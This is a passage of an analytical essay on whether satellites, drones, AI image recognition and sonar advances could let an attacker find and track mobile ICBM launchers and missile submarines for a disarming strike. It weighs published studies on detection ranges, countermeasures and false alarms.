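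Li examined an American plan for 21 radar satellites of this kind, which were meant to track important mobile targets "from birth to death". Eight satellites spaced around one orbit would keep a place beneath it in constant view, and about three such rings would cover everything between 65 degrees north and 65 degrees south. The plan used slightly fewer satellites than this and accepted short gaps in coverage.

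A radar satellite above the horizon may still fail to detect the launcher. Three-storey buildings three metres from the truck hide it from any satellite lower than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also cannot detect moving targets almost directly beneath it, so its chance of detecting a truck on such a street is less than one in four. The chance is slightly higher on a road between steep hills and almost zero on a road lined with mature trees on both sides.

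The radar also detects only movement towards or away from it. When a truck turns, it usually moves straight across the line of sight for a time and vanishes from the radar. Li estimates that each disappearance lasts 36 to 100 seconds. On an empty road the radar can pick the truck up again, but at a busy junction the operator may not know which of several vehicles is the launcher.

A defender can also make the truck harder to detect by covering it with a flat-sided cabinet that reflects radar waves away from the satellite. An object's radar cross-section, in square metres, measures how strongly it reflects radar. The smaller the cross-section, the closer a satellite has to be to detect the truck, so the searcher needs more satellites to keep watch, and Li calculated how many.

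| Radar cross-section of the launcher | Greatest detection range | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m² (no cover) | 2,800 km | 21 |
| 2 m² | 1,970 km | 50 |
| 0.2 m² | 1,310 km | 200 |
| 0.01 m² (theoretical limit) | 1,033 km | 2,139 |

The last figure is, if anything, too low, because at a range of 1,033 kilometres the radar on a satellite 1,000 kilometres up points almost straight down, into its blind spot. Li concluded that a radar constellation would become too expensive long before that point, and that the side hiding its missiles had the advantage.

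His judgement about cost has held up least well. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the price of putting a kilogram into low orbit fell from about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle to $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. By April 2024, SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink communications satellites in orbit, built for about $250,000 each, so a constellation of two thousand satellites is no longer absurd. Radar satellites are harder to build than communications satellites, though, because they have to illuminate the ground with their own powerful pulses.

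Published estimates still differ widely. MacDonald simulated several satellite constellations and attacks on model nuclear forces in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Hide and Seek*, three years after his exchange with Lieber and Press. He found that tracking launchers would take at least 50 radar satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures, some of which defenders already have, would probably defeat the system. The American programme that preceded the one Li studied was expected to run 24 satellites for twenty years for less than $10 billion, but Congress ended it in 2000 because it doubted the costs and the schedule.

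In the 2026 essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale is more optimistic about the searcher's chances. Radar satellites already pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, and commercial ones can image moving objects the size of a truck. The United States plans a new constellation for tracking moving vehicles, with the first launch in 2028 and continuous coverage as a goal. In pimpale's view, a government could already build a network to follow trucks across a whole country without advanced AI.

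Continuous satellite coverage would remove a simple defence. At present a crew can work out when satellites will pass and wait under a roof until they have gone. As the gaps in coverage shrink, the launcher has to spend more of its time hiding, and with no gaps it cannot move in the open unseen. More satellites would also view the ground from more angles, which would shrink the shadows behind hills and buildings that Li relied on, although pimpale concedes that deep valleys would still be hidden.

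MacDonald and pimpale largely agree that defenders could counter radar tracking cheaply. But according to pimpale, a defender would need weeks or months to put up the necessary covers, so its launchers would be exposed in the meantime if an attacker had built its network in secret. MacDonald thinks the defender would already own some of the countermeasures, which would shorten that period. The exposure would also help the attacker only if a war occurred during that period. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles, so any such advantage may be brief.

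### Drones, ground sensors and intercepted signals

Drones can circle over an area for hours and watch a launcher from close range, which satellites cannot do. But Russian and Chinese air defences can shoot most of them down, most are slow, and each sees only what is in its line of sight. Sending dozens ahead of an attack would also warn the defender. For these reasons pimpale treats drones as a last resort, for use once the attacker has cut the defender's communications and gained some time.

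Conditions for drones were much better in Iran in June 2025. Israel destroyed many of Iran's air defences in the first days of a twelve-day war, and its aircraft and drones then patrolled western Iran, attacking launchers as they appeared. The Israeli military said it had destroyed about half of Iran's missile launchers. Even if that is right, Iran was still firing missiles on the last morning of the war.

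The Israeli campaign against Iran shows that hunting mobile launchers has become more productive since 1991, at least for an attacker with aircraft overhead, but it is weak evidence that a disarming strike would work. An attacker would have to find Russian or Chinese launchers while those countries' air defences were still working. Iran was also firing conventional missiles in repeated salvos, and each launch showed Israel where to look. Destroying a launcher after it has fired is useful in a conventional war because the crew cannot reload it, but in a nuclear war the missile already launched may destroy a city.

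Ground sensors avoid the problem of air defences. An attacker could disguise cameras and microphones as rocks beside likely routes and have them report by satellite. They would still work if the launchers moved under cover, but they would detect only what passed them, so good coverage would take many. A defender who found one would probably search the whole route and find the rest. Placing them on closed military roads would be harder.

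Intercepted signals can reveal a launcher from much farther away. A crew can reveal itself by transmitting its position or acknowledging an order, so a careful crew keeps radio silence and only receives broadcasts, which reveals almost nothing. But headquarters then knows less about where its launchers are and whether they can fire. Hackers might also collect dashboard-camera footage from other road users, and civilians post pictures of military convoys online. These clues are patchy, but satellite operators can use them to decide where to look.

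### Telling a launcher from a lorry

Images are of little use unless a person or software recognizes the launcher in them. Human analysts could not examine constant radar and optical images of a country the size of China in time for a strike on a moving truck, so object-recognition software searches the images first and passes a short list of possible launchers to people or other sensors.

The E-8 JSTARS, an older American radar aircraft, could tell tanks from trucks, and Pimpale infers that the new satellites almost certainly will too. But tanks run on tracks and a missile launcher is itself a truck, so telling it from a crane or a tanker lorry of similar length is much harder. The defender can also choose what the launcher looks like.

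Mobile launchers are harder to identify because they are rare among other vehicles. Suppose a region contains 100 launchers and 99,900 other heavy vehicles, and the software classifies each vehicle correctly 99 percent of the time. It will find 99 of the launchers but also mark 999 ordinary vehicles as launchers, so about ten out of eleven alarms will be false. If the attacker has to use eight warheads on every alarm, the strike will require nearly 9,000.

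Data fusion, which combines the output of many sensors into one estimate of where a target is, can reduce the false alarms. If radar and a camera each have the same 99 percent accuracy, their mistakes are unrelated, and the attacker acts only when both identify a launcher, the false alarms fall from 999 to about ten and the attacker still finds 98 launchers. This is the best argument that AI-assisted searching could succeed. But the calculation depends on the mistakes being unrelated, and the defender can do a good deal to make both sensors err at once, for example by putting a canvas cover of the right shape on a chassis of the right length.

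Image-recognition software has weaknesses that human analysts lack. Horowitz and colleagues point out that an opponent can give neural networks, which most such software now uses, input designed to make them misidentify an object with high confidence. Training on such examples helps, but in 2019 they knew of no full solution. Researchers have since shown that printed patterns on a car's roof, or on the ground around it, can make a detector overlook the car in aerial photographs. An opponent can also corrupt the data used to train the network. Both methods are easier if the side hiding its launchers knows which software the other side uses, and the other side has good reason to keep that secret.

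### Tunnels, decoys and the fog of war

Hiding launchers underground is the oldest defence against satellites and still one of the best. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Underground Great Wall and Nuclear Deterrence* describes a network of missile tunnels 3,017 miles (about 4,900 kilometres) long and places China's most important underground positions in the northern mountains, among steep cliffs and canyons. A launcher that enters a tunnel can leave by another exit, perhaps at night or under cloud, and the attacker has to find it again. The tunnels are most vulnerable at their entrances, which do not move, and in 2025 Israel bombed the entrances of Iranian missile tunnels to trap the launchers inside. To do the same to China, an attacker would need to know every exit across a very large area.

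Where there are no mountains, a defender can cover roads. In pimpale's account of how the contest would develop, the defender starts by stretching metal mesh over a few hundred miles of remote government road. The mesh is fine enough to block radar, as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. Cameras can see through it, so the defender adds opaque cloth. The attacker responds with satellites that use lasers to detect engine exhaust leaking out, though nobody has yet built one sensitive enough to detect a single truck's exhaust. The defender then has to seal and ventilate the covered roads, or run the trucks on electricity.

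Each step costs the defender more, and pimpale points out that the result would resemble the elaborate shelter schemes that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s. The launchers might survive, but they would no longer be cheap or able to use any road. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other's spending. Mesh and cloth are much cheaper than radar satellites, so the ratio favours the defender at first. It is less clear which side it would favour once the defender was building sealed tunnels.

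Defenders can also jam the radar. A jammer can hide everything near it by transmitting noise on the radar's frequency. A more sophisticated jammer sends back false echoes, which requires detailed knowledge of the radar's receiver. Because jammers reveal their own locations, defenders have to place some where there are no launchers.

An attacker who needs near-certainty has to strike convincing decoys as well as real launchers. By Li's figures, each such decoy, moving at 40 kilometres an hour, absorbs at least eight warheads. A convincing decoy needs a heavy vehicle, a crew, and the escorts and habits of a real unit, so large numbers of them would take people away from the missiles. But a truck with an empty canister costs far less than a missile and its warheads.

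Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes the strongest claim on the defender's side. According to Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), he argues that AI may help those who deceive more than those who search, and so act as a "fog of war machine" that helps nuclear deterrence hold. Fetter and Sankaran also acknowledge that the technologies that help searchers offer new ways to deceive them. A defender could, for example, run image-recognition software on photographs of its own launchers and change the covers until the software no longer recognizes the launchers. It could also plan the movements of a hundred decoys so that none looks staged.

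The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that mobile launchers are becoming harder to hide. Cloud, darkness or paint could once conceal them from a camera, but what defeats one kind of sensor may do nothing against another, and several kinds can now be used at once. Combined radar and optical coverage could also follow launchers over wider areas than before. The article adds that these systems depend on data networks and satellite links, which give the defender new targets.

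The Cipher Brief is right about hiding, but its point does not fully apply to decoys. The effect of adding sensors depends on how the attacker treats disagreement between them. An attacker that strikes only when every sensor agrees will seldom waste warheads on decoys, but it will miss any launcher that hides from even one sensor. If the attacker strikes whenever any one sensor reports a launcher, hiding becomes very difficult, but a decoy has to fool only one sensor to draw fire. In the earlier example, this looser rule would catch nearly every launcher but also flag about 2,000 ordinary vehicles. A disarming strike would fail if many launchers escaped or if it had to cover thousands of false targets. More sensors therefore make the defender's job harder, but the attacker must still choose between missing launchers and striking false targets.

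Deception works best against sensors the deceiver understands, and a defender who has never heard of a particular satellite cannot test a cover against it. An attacker, however, cannot check its results before the war. It can count 132 launchers and still not know how many are canvas decoys, because it can only find out by striking them. Geist's conclusion is therefore only partly right. AI could favour the searcher for a time in a particular country, but it cannot easily give a cautious leader the confidence needed for a disarming strike.

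### How much uncertainty China needs

Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, argued in the 2013 article *Certainty of Uncertainty* that China's deterrent has long depended on "first strike uncertainty". Under this principle, China does not need to guarantee that it can retaliate, as long as no enemy can be confident of destroying all its nuclear weapons. The uncertainty still has to be high enough to deter.

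Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to assess whether China could have retaliated after a Soviet attack in 1984 or American attacks in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured". Since China nonetheless acted as though it had an adequate deterrent, Wu infers that its standard for effective deterrence is very low. China would then share the view of theorists who think that the mere possibility of retaliation deters.

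That inference is open to doubt. Nobody attacked China in those years, but perhaps nobody wanted to, and China may have accepted an unsafe force only because it could not afford a safer one. It has recently dug hundreds of silos and multiplied its mobile launchers, which suggests that it came to want more certainty. The model's last case also predates most of that growth and most of the new satellites.

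Chinese officials can sound much more confident. Liu, in the *South China Morning Post*, quotes Wang Xiangsui, a former senior colonel, as telling a closed meeting that two decades of work on defences, including the tunnels, had guaranteed China's security even in the worst case. Wang had an interest in saying so. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, is much less confident. It considers China's submarines and bombers too weak to rely on, which leaves China dependent mostly on its mobile missiles, and it uses Wu's model to assess them.

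If each of China's current 132 mobile ICBM launchers carried three warheads, four surviving launchers would reach Lieber and Press's threshold of a dozen warheads. To keep China below that threshold, an attacker would have to destroy at least 129 launchers, or nearly 98 percent. Israel claimed to have destroyed about half of Iran's launchers, even though its aircraft were operating over Iran and each launch revealed the launcher's position.

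## Detecting a submerged missile submarine

A missile submarine depends on concealment even more than a mobile launcher does. An American one can carry 20 missiles, and one or two torpedoes would sink it, so an attacker gains far more by finding it than by finding a mobile launcher. But the sea blocks most of the sensors used to search on land. Light and radar waves penetrate water from a few centimetres to about 100 metres, whereas sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres, and under some conditions thousands. Navies have therefore hunted submarines mainly by sound since the Second World War, according to *Climate Change and Military Power*, an article in the Texas National Security Review.

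Sonar uses sound to find objects under water. Passive sonar only listens, through underwater microphones called hydrophones. A nuclear submarine always makes some noise because its machinery has to run and its propeller has to turn. Its lowest-frequency sounds, between about 5 and 500 hertz, travel farthest. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound, or ping, and picks up the echo.

In the 1950s the United States began laying hydrophones on the ocean floor to detect Soviet submarines, and its navy eventually learned to tell individual boats apart by their sound. Lieber and Press rely on this record, but those Soviet boats were noisy, and designers have since made submarines far quieter by isolating the machinery from the hull and reshaping the propeller. Stefanick (2025), who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, judges in *Undersea nuclear forces* that passive sonar's range is shrinking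 against all submarines. Nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

Active sonar has become more important as submarines have become quieter. The operator controls how loud the ping is, so active sonar usually detects a modern submarine from farther away than passive sonar can. But the sound has to travel out and back, and most active sonars use frequencies of 1,000 to 10,000 hertz, which fade faster than lower frequencies. In the Yellow Sea, a sonar working at 10,000 hertz typically has a range of 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the sonar's depth. The submarine's crew can also hear the ping from much farther away than the searcher can detect the submarine, which gives them time to leave. An attacker who wants to locate every enemy submarine secretly before a first strike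 therefore has to rely mainly on passive sonar.

### The sonar equation

Engineers predict whether a passive sonar will detect a submarine by adding and subtracting six quantities in decibels (dB). The decibel scale is logarithmic: an extra 10 dB means ten times the power, and an extra 3 dB means about twice the power. The sonar detects the submarine if

SL − TL − NL + AG + PG ≥ DT

- SL, the source level, is the loudness of the submarine.
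- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the hydrophones.
- NL, the noise level, is the background sound of waves, ships and sea life, plus the noise of the searcher's own vessel.
- AG, the array gain, is the improvement from combining many hydrophones so that the sonar listens in one narrow direction.
- PG, the processing gain, is the improvement from computer analysis of the sound.
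- DT, the detection threshold, is how far a signal must stand out before the operator counts it as a detection.

In words, the submarine's loudness, less the transmission loss and the noise, plus the two gains, must reach the threshold.

Suppose the source level is 120 dB, the figure one Chinese source gave for China's Type 094 missile submarine. With illustrative values of 70 dB for noise, 15 dB for array gain, 10 dB for processing gain and 5 dB for the threshold, the sonar detects the submarine if the sound loses no more than 120 − 70 + 15 + 10 − 5 = 70 dB on the way.

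In deep open water, sound spreads out like the surface of a growing sphere, and the loss in decibels is 20 × log₁₀ of the distance in metres. A sonar that can tolerate a loss of 70 dB therefore has a range of about 3.2 kilometres. If better software adds 3 dB of processing gain, the sonar can tolerate a loss of 73 dB, and its range grows to about 4.5 kilometres, or 1.4 times as far.

Where the surface and seabed, or layers of water, trap the sound, it spreads as a widening cylinder, and the loss grows as only 10 × log₁₀ of the distance. If the sound spreads spherically for the first kilometre and cylindrically after that, the sonar's range is 10 kilometres, and the extra 3 dB doubles it to 20. Real ranges are shorter because water absorbs some of the sound and the seabed scatters some.

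Even a small gain in detection range matters to a navy that has to search a large area. A stationary sensor covers a circular area, so multiplying its range by 1.4 doubles that area and halves the number of sensors needed. Doubling its range cuts the number to a quarter.

Designers can undo all of this by making the submarine 3 dB quieter. The source level falls to 117 dB, the tolerable loss returns to 70 dB, and the ranges go back to 3.2 and 10 kilometres. But *Climate Change and Military Power* reports a general view that engineers have used up most of the opportunities for quieting, so the best submarines will improve only marginally. Countries that lag behind the United States have more room to improve.

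Searchers also face limits. Doubling the number of hydrophones adds about 3 dB of gain at best, and a longer array needs a longer vessel or more careful towing. Listening for longer also helps, but the sea distorts sound unevenly. The farther apart recordings are made in space or time, the less well they match and the less searchers gain by combining them.

### Noisy, shallow and warming seas

The two terms that neither side controls, transmission loss and noise, vary greatly. Stefanick reproduces a Chinese naval study estimating how far away American passive sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific.

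| | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrophones towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Long array of hydrophones on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

Missile submarines on patrol move slowly, so the first column matters most. A seabed array would cover only a small part of the strait by the study's lowest figure and about half of it by the highest.

In the deep central part of the South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100, or 20 dB, between winter and summer. East of Hainan, where China bases its missile submarines, a small change in direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 dB. A navy would need about seven 3 dB improvements to make up for 20 dB. Shipping has been raising noise by about 10 dB per decade in the Barents Sea, where Russia keeps many of its missile submarines. By the sonar equation, each 10 dB of added noise cuts a passive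 sonar's range to about a third if sound spreads spherically, and to a tenth if it spreads cylindrically.

Climate change will probably make submarines harder to hear in some seas. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, slightly faster where the water is warmer, and it bends towards water where it travels more slowly. When the sun warms the surface, sound from a ship's hull bends downwards, leaving a zone where a shallow submarine is hard to detect. Sonar crews call the daily version of this the afternoon effect.

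*Climate Change and Military Power* simulates how a century of warming would change transmission loss. The researchers took average temperatures and salinities for 1970–1999 and 2070–2099 from a climate model and ran an acoustic model for each period. Transmission loss rose significantly in the North Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay and moderately in the Greenland Sea, the Sea of Japan and the Philippine Sea. It changed only modestly near Tenerife and not significantly in the South China Sea. Detection ranges would therefore shrink in most of the areas studied.

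The simulations assume a worst-case path for greenhouse gas emissions and hold every other term of the sonar equation constant, so they isolate the effect of warming and do not forecast how easy detection will be. They also concern the end of the century, when both sonar and submarines will be different. For the next few decades, the seasonal and local variations matter much more. The lack of change in the South China Sea means that warming would do little to protect Chinese submarines there.

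### What machine learning adds to sonar

Sonar software tests incoming sound thousands or millions of times an hour and, as in the search for mobile launchers, has to trade missed targets against false alarms by setting a detection threshold. Suppose it makes a million tests an hour and the readings from noise alone follow a bell curve. If noise exceeds the threshold once in a million tests, the crew gets one false alarm an hour. A submarine whose signal is, on average, just strong enough to reach that threshold has a 50 percent chance of being detected in each test. Lowering the threshold until noise exceeds it once in a thousand tests raises that chance to about 95 percent but produces a thousand false alarms an hour.

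Machine learning can improve this trade-off. Engineers usually turn the sound into a picture of how loud each pitch is over time, in which a submarine's machinery may leave faint, steady lines. A neural network trained on many such pictures can pick out broken lines that simpler software misses and learn to ignore ships and whales that would otherwise set off alarms. With fewer false alarms, operators can set a lower threshold. In the sonar equation, this improvement counts as more processing gain or a lower detection threshold.

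There is good evidence that neural networks help with some tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Underwater Acoustic Target Positioning and Tracking* (2025) reports that they can locate sound sources without much prior knowledge of the local water. Older tracking models rely on mathematical assumptions that cause errors when the sea does not fit them. Stefanick agrees that neural networks can outperform conventional software when they have enough data. He adds that the most successful versions combine neural networks with ocean physics, and that nobody has published a full analysis of how well they perform as noise and sound conditions change.

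Software can use only the information that reaches the hydrophones, so it may recover almost nothing if the submarine's sound is far weaker than the random noise. Published neural networks still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise, and the signal from a missile submarine moving slowly at long range is weak.

The second limit is training data. ShipsEar and DeepShip, two widely used public collections of ship noise, contain about 3 and 47 hours of recordings. In *ONCship*, Cao, Zhang and Zhang (October 2026) presented a collection of 4,521 hours, taken from 20,000 hours of hydrophone recordings off western Canada. They trained a network on it together with a large collection of ordinary sounds, then added a simple classifier and tested it on DeepShip. It assigned ships to the correct one of four categories 62 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing.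 In another test, networks identified individual ships, all of which they had trained on, correctly just over half the time.

These results are respectable, but the ships were mostly commercial vessels that broadcast their identity by radio, which let the researchers match each noise to a ship. A missile submarine on patrol sends no such broadcast. Navies have secret recordings of submarines that university researchers lack, but they still have few chances to record the newest and quietest boats, the ones they most need to recognize.

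Active sonar also lacks training data. *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (2025) attributes the shortage to cost, recording time and security. To get round it, the paper describes training a network on sounds in air, then adjusting it with a smaller set of sonar recordings. In *Deep learning for echo sounder data*, Malde (2026) found only "rather modest results" from a decade of neural networks in a related civilian field. Echo sounders are downward-pointing active sonars that scientists use to study marine life, so military secrecy does not restrict the data. Malde still found too few good shared datasets, and argued that methods borrowed from image recognition do not suit sound well enough.

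In a July 2026 test during the Rim of the Pacific exercise near Hawaii, US Navy helicopters dropped sonobuoys (floating sonar sensors that report by radio) and passed their data to SensorMAX, an AI system built by Lockheed Martin. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes how operators on the ground labelled new sounds, retrained the system on them and sent the update back to the helicopter. Lockheed says that each round of retraining takes less than five minutes and that a crew can now monitor eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before.

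Those figures measure how quickly crews can work, not how far away they can hear a submarine. But if a crew's attention was the bottleneck and the buoys' detection circles do not overlap, monitoring eight buoys instead of four doubles the area covered, as would 3 dB of extra gain when sound spreads spherically. Rapid retraining should also help when a submarine sounds different from the recordings on file, but an enemy could exploit retraining by playing false sounds in the hope that operators label them as a submarine.

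Chinese media claimed in 2025 that researchers in China had developed an AI system that combines sonobuoy data with measurements of water temperature and salinity. The idea is sensible, since temperature and salinity affect how sound bends. Such a system could better estimate where a sound came from, though it would still need to detect the sound.

### Searching for wakes

A moving submarine pushes water aside, and some of that disturbance reaches the surface. The sea rises slightly directly above the boat, forming a Bernoulli hump, and a V-shaped wake spreads out behind. Radar satellites can map very small changes in the roughness of the sea, and the American satellite SeaSat showed in 1978 that radar images of the surface could reveal the shape of the seabed.

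*Non-acoustic Submarine Detection* (Lisman, 2019) gives the example of an Ohio-class submarine, the type that carries America's submarine missiles. It raises the surface by 1.6 centimetres when it travels at 10 metres per second at a depth of 100 metres. The height of this hump is proportional to the square of the speed, so at a quarter of that speed, about 5 knots, it would be a millimetre. Lisman writes that radar satellites cannot detect a rise that small, and ordinary waves are hundreds or thousands of times higher. Going deeper shrinks the hump further.

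Submarines also leave turbulence and small temperature differences that may reach the surface some distance behind them. Soviet and American scientists studied these effects intensively from the 1970s, and Chinese researchers have simulated them more recently. In a simulation that Stefanick quotes, radar could identify a wake in the right circumstances, but was much less likely to do so if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. Stefanick knows of no evidence that satellites can reliably find and follow missile submarines in this way. He thinks radar, especially on aircraft, could help find fast submarines in shallow water.

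Sea life can also reveal a submarine. In 1918 the German submarine U-34 disturbed glowing plankton in the Strait of Gibraltar, and Allied forces saw the light and sank the submarine. American and Soviet researchers later tried to detect the glow with instruments, but seawater absorbs it quickly, and whales and shoals of fish also cause it.

### Lasers

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. Blue-green light penetrates seawater best, and a submarine can show up either as an early reflection or as a dark gap where light should have come back. Lisman reports that an American airborne system has worked to a depth of 200 metres, and that some expect lidar to reach 500 metres, based on a Chinese satellite project called Guanlan. Water absorbs and scatters the light on the way down and back, so each extra metre of depth removes a fixed fraction of the remaining signal.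 Reaching 500 metres is therefore much more than 2.5 times as hard as reaching 200.

Stefanick estimates the laser power a satellite would need to detect a submarine. The satellite moves about 7,000 metres per second, and to register an object ten metres wide it would have to fire about three pulses while passing over it, or some 2,000 pulses per second. At one joule per pulse, the minimum in one published simulation, the laser would need about 2 kilowatts, compared with around 10 kilowatts for the least powerful laser weapons.

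The satellite's laser would examine only a line about as wide as the submarine's hull. To put an average of three pulses on a submarine anywhere in a strip ten kilometres wide, the satellite would need to fire roughly 95,000 pulses a second, at a power of about 95 kilowatts. Clouds, which cover the Taiwan Strait between 50 and nearly 80 percent of the time, would also block the beam. The submarine's owner could add floating objects of the right size as decoys, or shine a weak light upwards from the surface to drown out the reflection. Lidar on low-flying aircraft needs much less power and avoids some of the clouds, but each aircraft covers little ocean and has to fly where enemy fighters can reach it.

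### Magnetic and quantum sensors

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a magnetic sensor must be eight times as sensitive to work from twice as far away. Stefanick puts the detection range at about 1,000 metres, and *Climate Change and Military Power* gives 1,500 metres at most. Aircraft therefore use these sensors mainly to confirm the position of a submarine that sonar has already roughly located.

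Quantum magnetometers measure magnetic fields through the behaviour of atoms or superconducting circuits, and can be far more sensitive than older types. Lisman mentions a laser-based helium sensor that could be 20 to 30 times as sensitive as those on American patrol aircraft. By the cube rule, that would extend a range of 1 kilometre to about 3. Some people claim that quantum sensors could detect submarines from 6 kilometres, which would require a 216-fold improvement in sensitivity.

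A more sensitive magnetic sensor also picks up more false signals, because the Earth's field fluctuates and shipwrecks and rocks distort it. Comparing readings from several sensors a short distance apart can remove fluctuations that affect them all equally, as a Japanese-led team demonstrated with superconducting sensors in 2000. Navies can make submarines harder to detect by building them with less magnetic metal or fitting electromagnets that cancel the hull's field. Lisman says such electromagnets can be 99 percent effective. Because the hull's field weakens with the cube of distance, that would cut a sensor's range to between a fifth and a quarter of its original value.

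Other physical traces are detectable only at even shorter range or are too small to resolve. The hull's electric field stands out from natural noise only within tens of metres. Gravity sensors on ships and aircraft have a resolution of 1 to 10 kilometres, far too coarse to pick out a submarine about 170 metres long.

### Fibre-optic cables on the seabed

A sound wave slightly stretches and squeezes an optical fibre, which alters the laser light passing through it. Engineers can measure those changes to use a fibre as a string of hydrophones many kilometres long. According to a report quoted by Stefanick, China completed a shore-based fibre-optic array in 2010. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi, about $300 million, on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

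Fibre-optic sensors are still passive sonar, so the sonar equation applies to them. They let a navy install more sensors and longer arrays, which adds array gain, and send all the data ashore for processing, but they do not make the submarine louder. The Chinese estimates for the Miyako Strait, which give detection ranges of 5 to 63 kilometres against slow submarines, are a reasonable guide to what a good seabed array can do. Cables work best across straits and near bases, where submarines have to pass and the owner can repair the cables.

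Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe Transparent Ocean, a Chinese plan for five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. They consider it a serious threat to American submarines in the western Pacific. Horowitz (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, was more guarded and called his conclusions tentative because little about the programme is public.

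### Will the oceans become transparent?

Two studies published six years apart reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether sensing technologies will expose missile submarines. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, Australian National University, 2020) estimated an 80 percent chance that the oceans will be transparent by the 2050s, meaning that navies could sense the water finely enough to detect large objects such as submarines.

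The researchers held a workshop to list the advances that might matter, and did not calculate detection ranges. They linked the advances in a model using Intelfuze, a program that intelligence analysts use to combine uncertain opinions. Better batteries, for example, make a network of underwater drones more likely, which makes it more likely that some state will build a dense web of sensors. Each question had two possible answers, which both started at 50 percent. The researchers then set the links between advances at 75 or 90 percent and added opinions drawn from 16 publications. When they changed the model's assumptions, the estimate rose to 88 percent if submarines made no progress in hiding and fell to 71 percent if the searcher had no geographical advantage.

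Williams (2020), a member of the team, describes the model in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* as inherently subjective and expects it to change as evidence arrives. She considers it a strength that anyone can inspect and revise the inputs. Those inputs show where the high estimate came from. The researchers drew 26 opinions from publications about advances that would help detection, and in 23 cases the opinion was that the advance was 90 percent likely. One publication was about finding sharks from the DNA they leave in the water, and the researchers used it as evidence that new sensors will detect quiet submarines.

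In the model, each advance also raises the estimate separately, although a working sensor network may need all of them. If the network needed five advances, in ocean modelling, computing, underwater communication, batteries and sensors, and each had an independent 90 percent chance, the chance of getting all five would be 59 percent. The advances are probably related, so the true figure would be higher, but the result still depends heavily on how the model combines its inputs.

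*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), published in *International Security*, examines what physics would allow each detection technology to do. An earlier talk by Sanchez, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, describes the method as a broad survey with order-of-magnitude calculations, meant to be right to within a factor of ten. Sanchez concluded that only AI processing of passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually, and that a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely in the coming decades.

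He rejects quantum sensors and more advanced hydrophones because they do not address what currently limits detection. A good hydrophone already picks up the background noise of the sea, so a more sensitive one would pick up more of both the submarine and the noise. He rejects satellites and lidar because, although they address real limits, they would need advances far beyond anything that seems plausible in the foreseeable future.

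Sanchez's method suits the question better because it tests whether a given sensor could detect a given submarine. Stefanick independently reached a similar result, that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for retaliation for at least the next 20 years. The Australian approach has the advantage of allowing for inventions that nobody can yet describe, and there will be some over thirty years. But it offers no good way to estimate how likely they are, and its high figure mostly reflects the researchers' general optimism about technology.

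### What would change Sanchez's verdict

Sanchez judged AI by unclassified research, so the most direct challenge to that judgement would be evidence of a much larger processing gain than researchers have published. In the earlier example, multiplying a sonar's range by ten takes 10 dB if the sound spreads cylindrically and 20 dB if it spreads spherically. A convincing test would have to show a gain of that size against a quiet submarine at sea, in varying conditions, without too many false alarms. A secret programme might already have achieved this, and outsiders would probably not know.

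A sensor that exploited a different physical effect could also change this conclusion. If a magnetic sensor could detect a submarine 6 kilometres away, an aircraft flying at 400 kilometres an hour could search a strip 12 kilometres wide, or 4,800 square kilometres an hour. A hundred such aircraft could search 10 million square kilometres, about the smallest area in which American missile submarines might hide, in 21 hours. The submarines would keep moving and the crews would have to check every shipwreck, but the search would no longer be hopeless. Stefanick urges the United States to keep studying ocean physics and testing new sensors, in case some combination of effects that nobody has considered proves useful.

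If AI systems do much of the work of designing sensors and analysing ocean data, advances that Sanchez expects to take decades could arrive sooner. Any new detection method would still have to extract a signal from the sea, and calculations such as those for lidar would still apply.

The threat also varies by country. Sanchez found no meaningful near-term threat to forces that are survivable now, but some of China's submarines may not be. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence rated China's Type 094 as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, although Chinese sources say that later versions are quieter. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the US Navy to be sure of finding them in a crisis. When sound spreads spherically, passive sonar can detect a submarine from about three times as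 far away if it is 10 dB louder. A gradual improvement in sonar that left American submarines safe could therefore expose some Chinese ones.

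## Following every submarine until the strike

Detecting a missile submarine once does little for an attacker who wants to disarm its owner. Even at a quiet 5 knots, a boat can be more than 200 kilometres away a day later. The attacker also has to sink every boat at sea at almost the same moment, because the crew of any boat it misses can still fire. It must therefore find each one and stay close enough to sink it until the order to strike arrives. Navies call this trailing. It is the hardest part of strategic anti-submarine warfare, the work of finding, following and being ready to sink the enemy's missile submarines.

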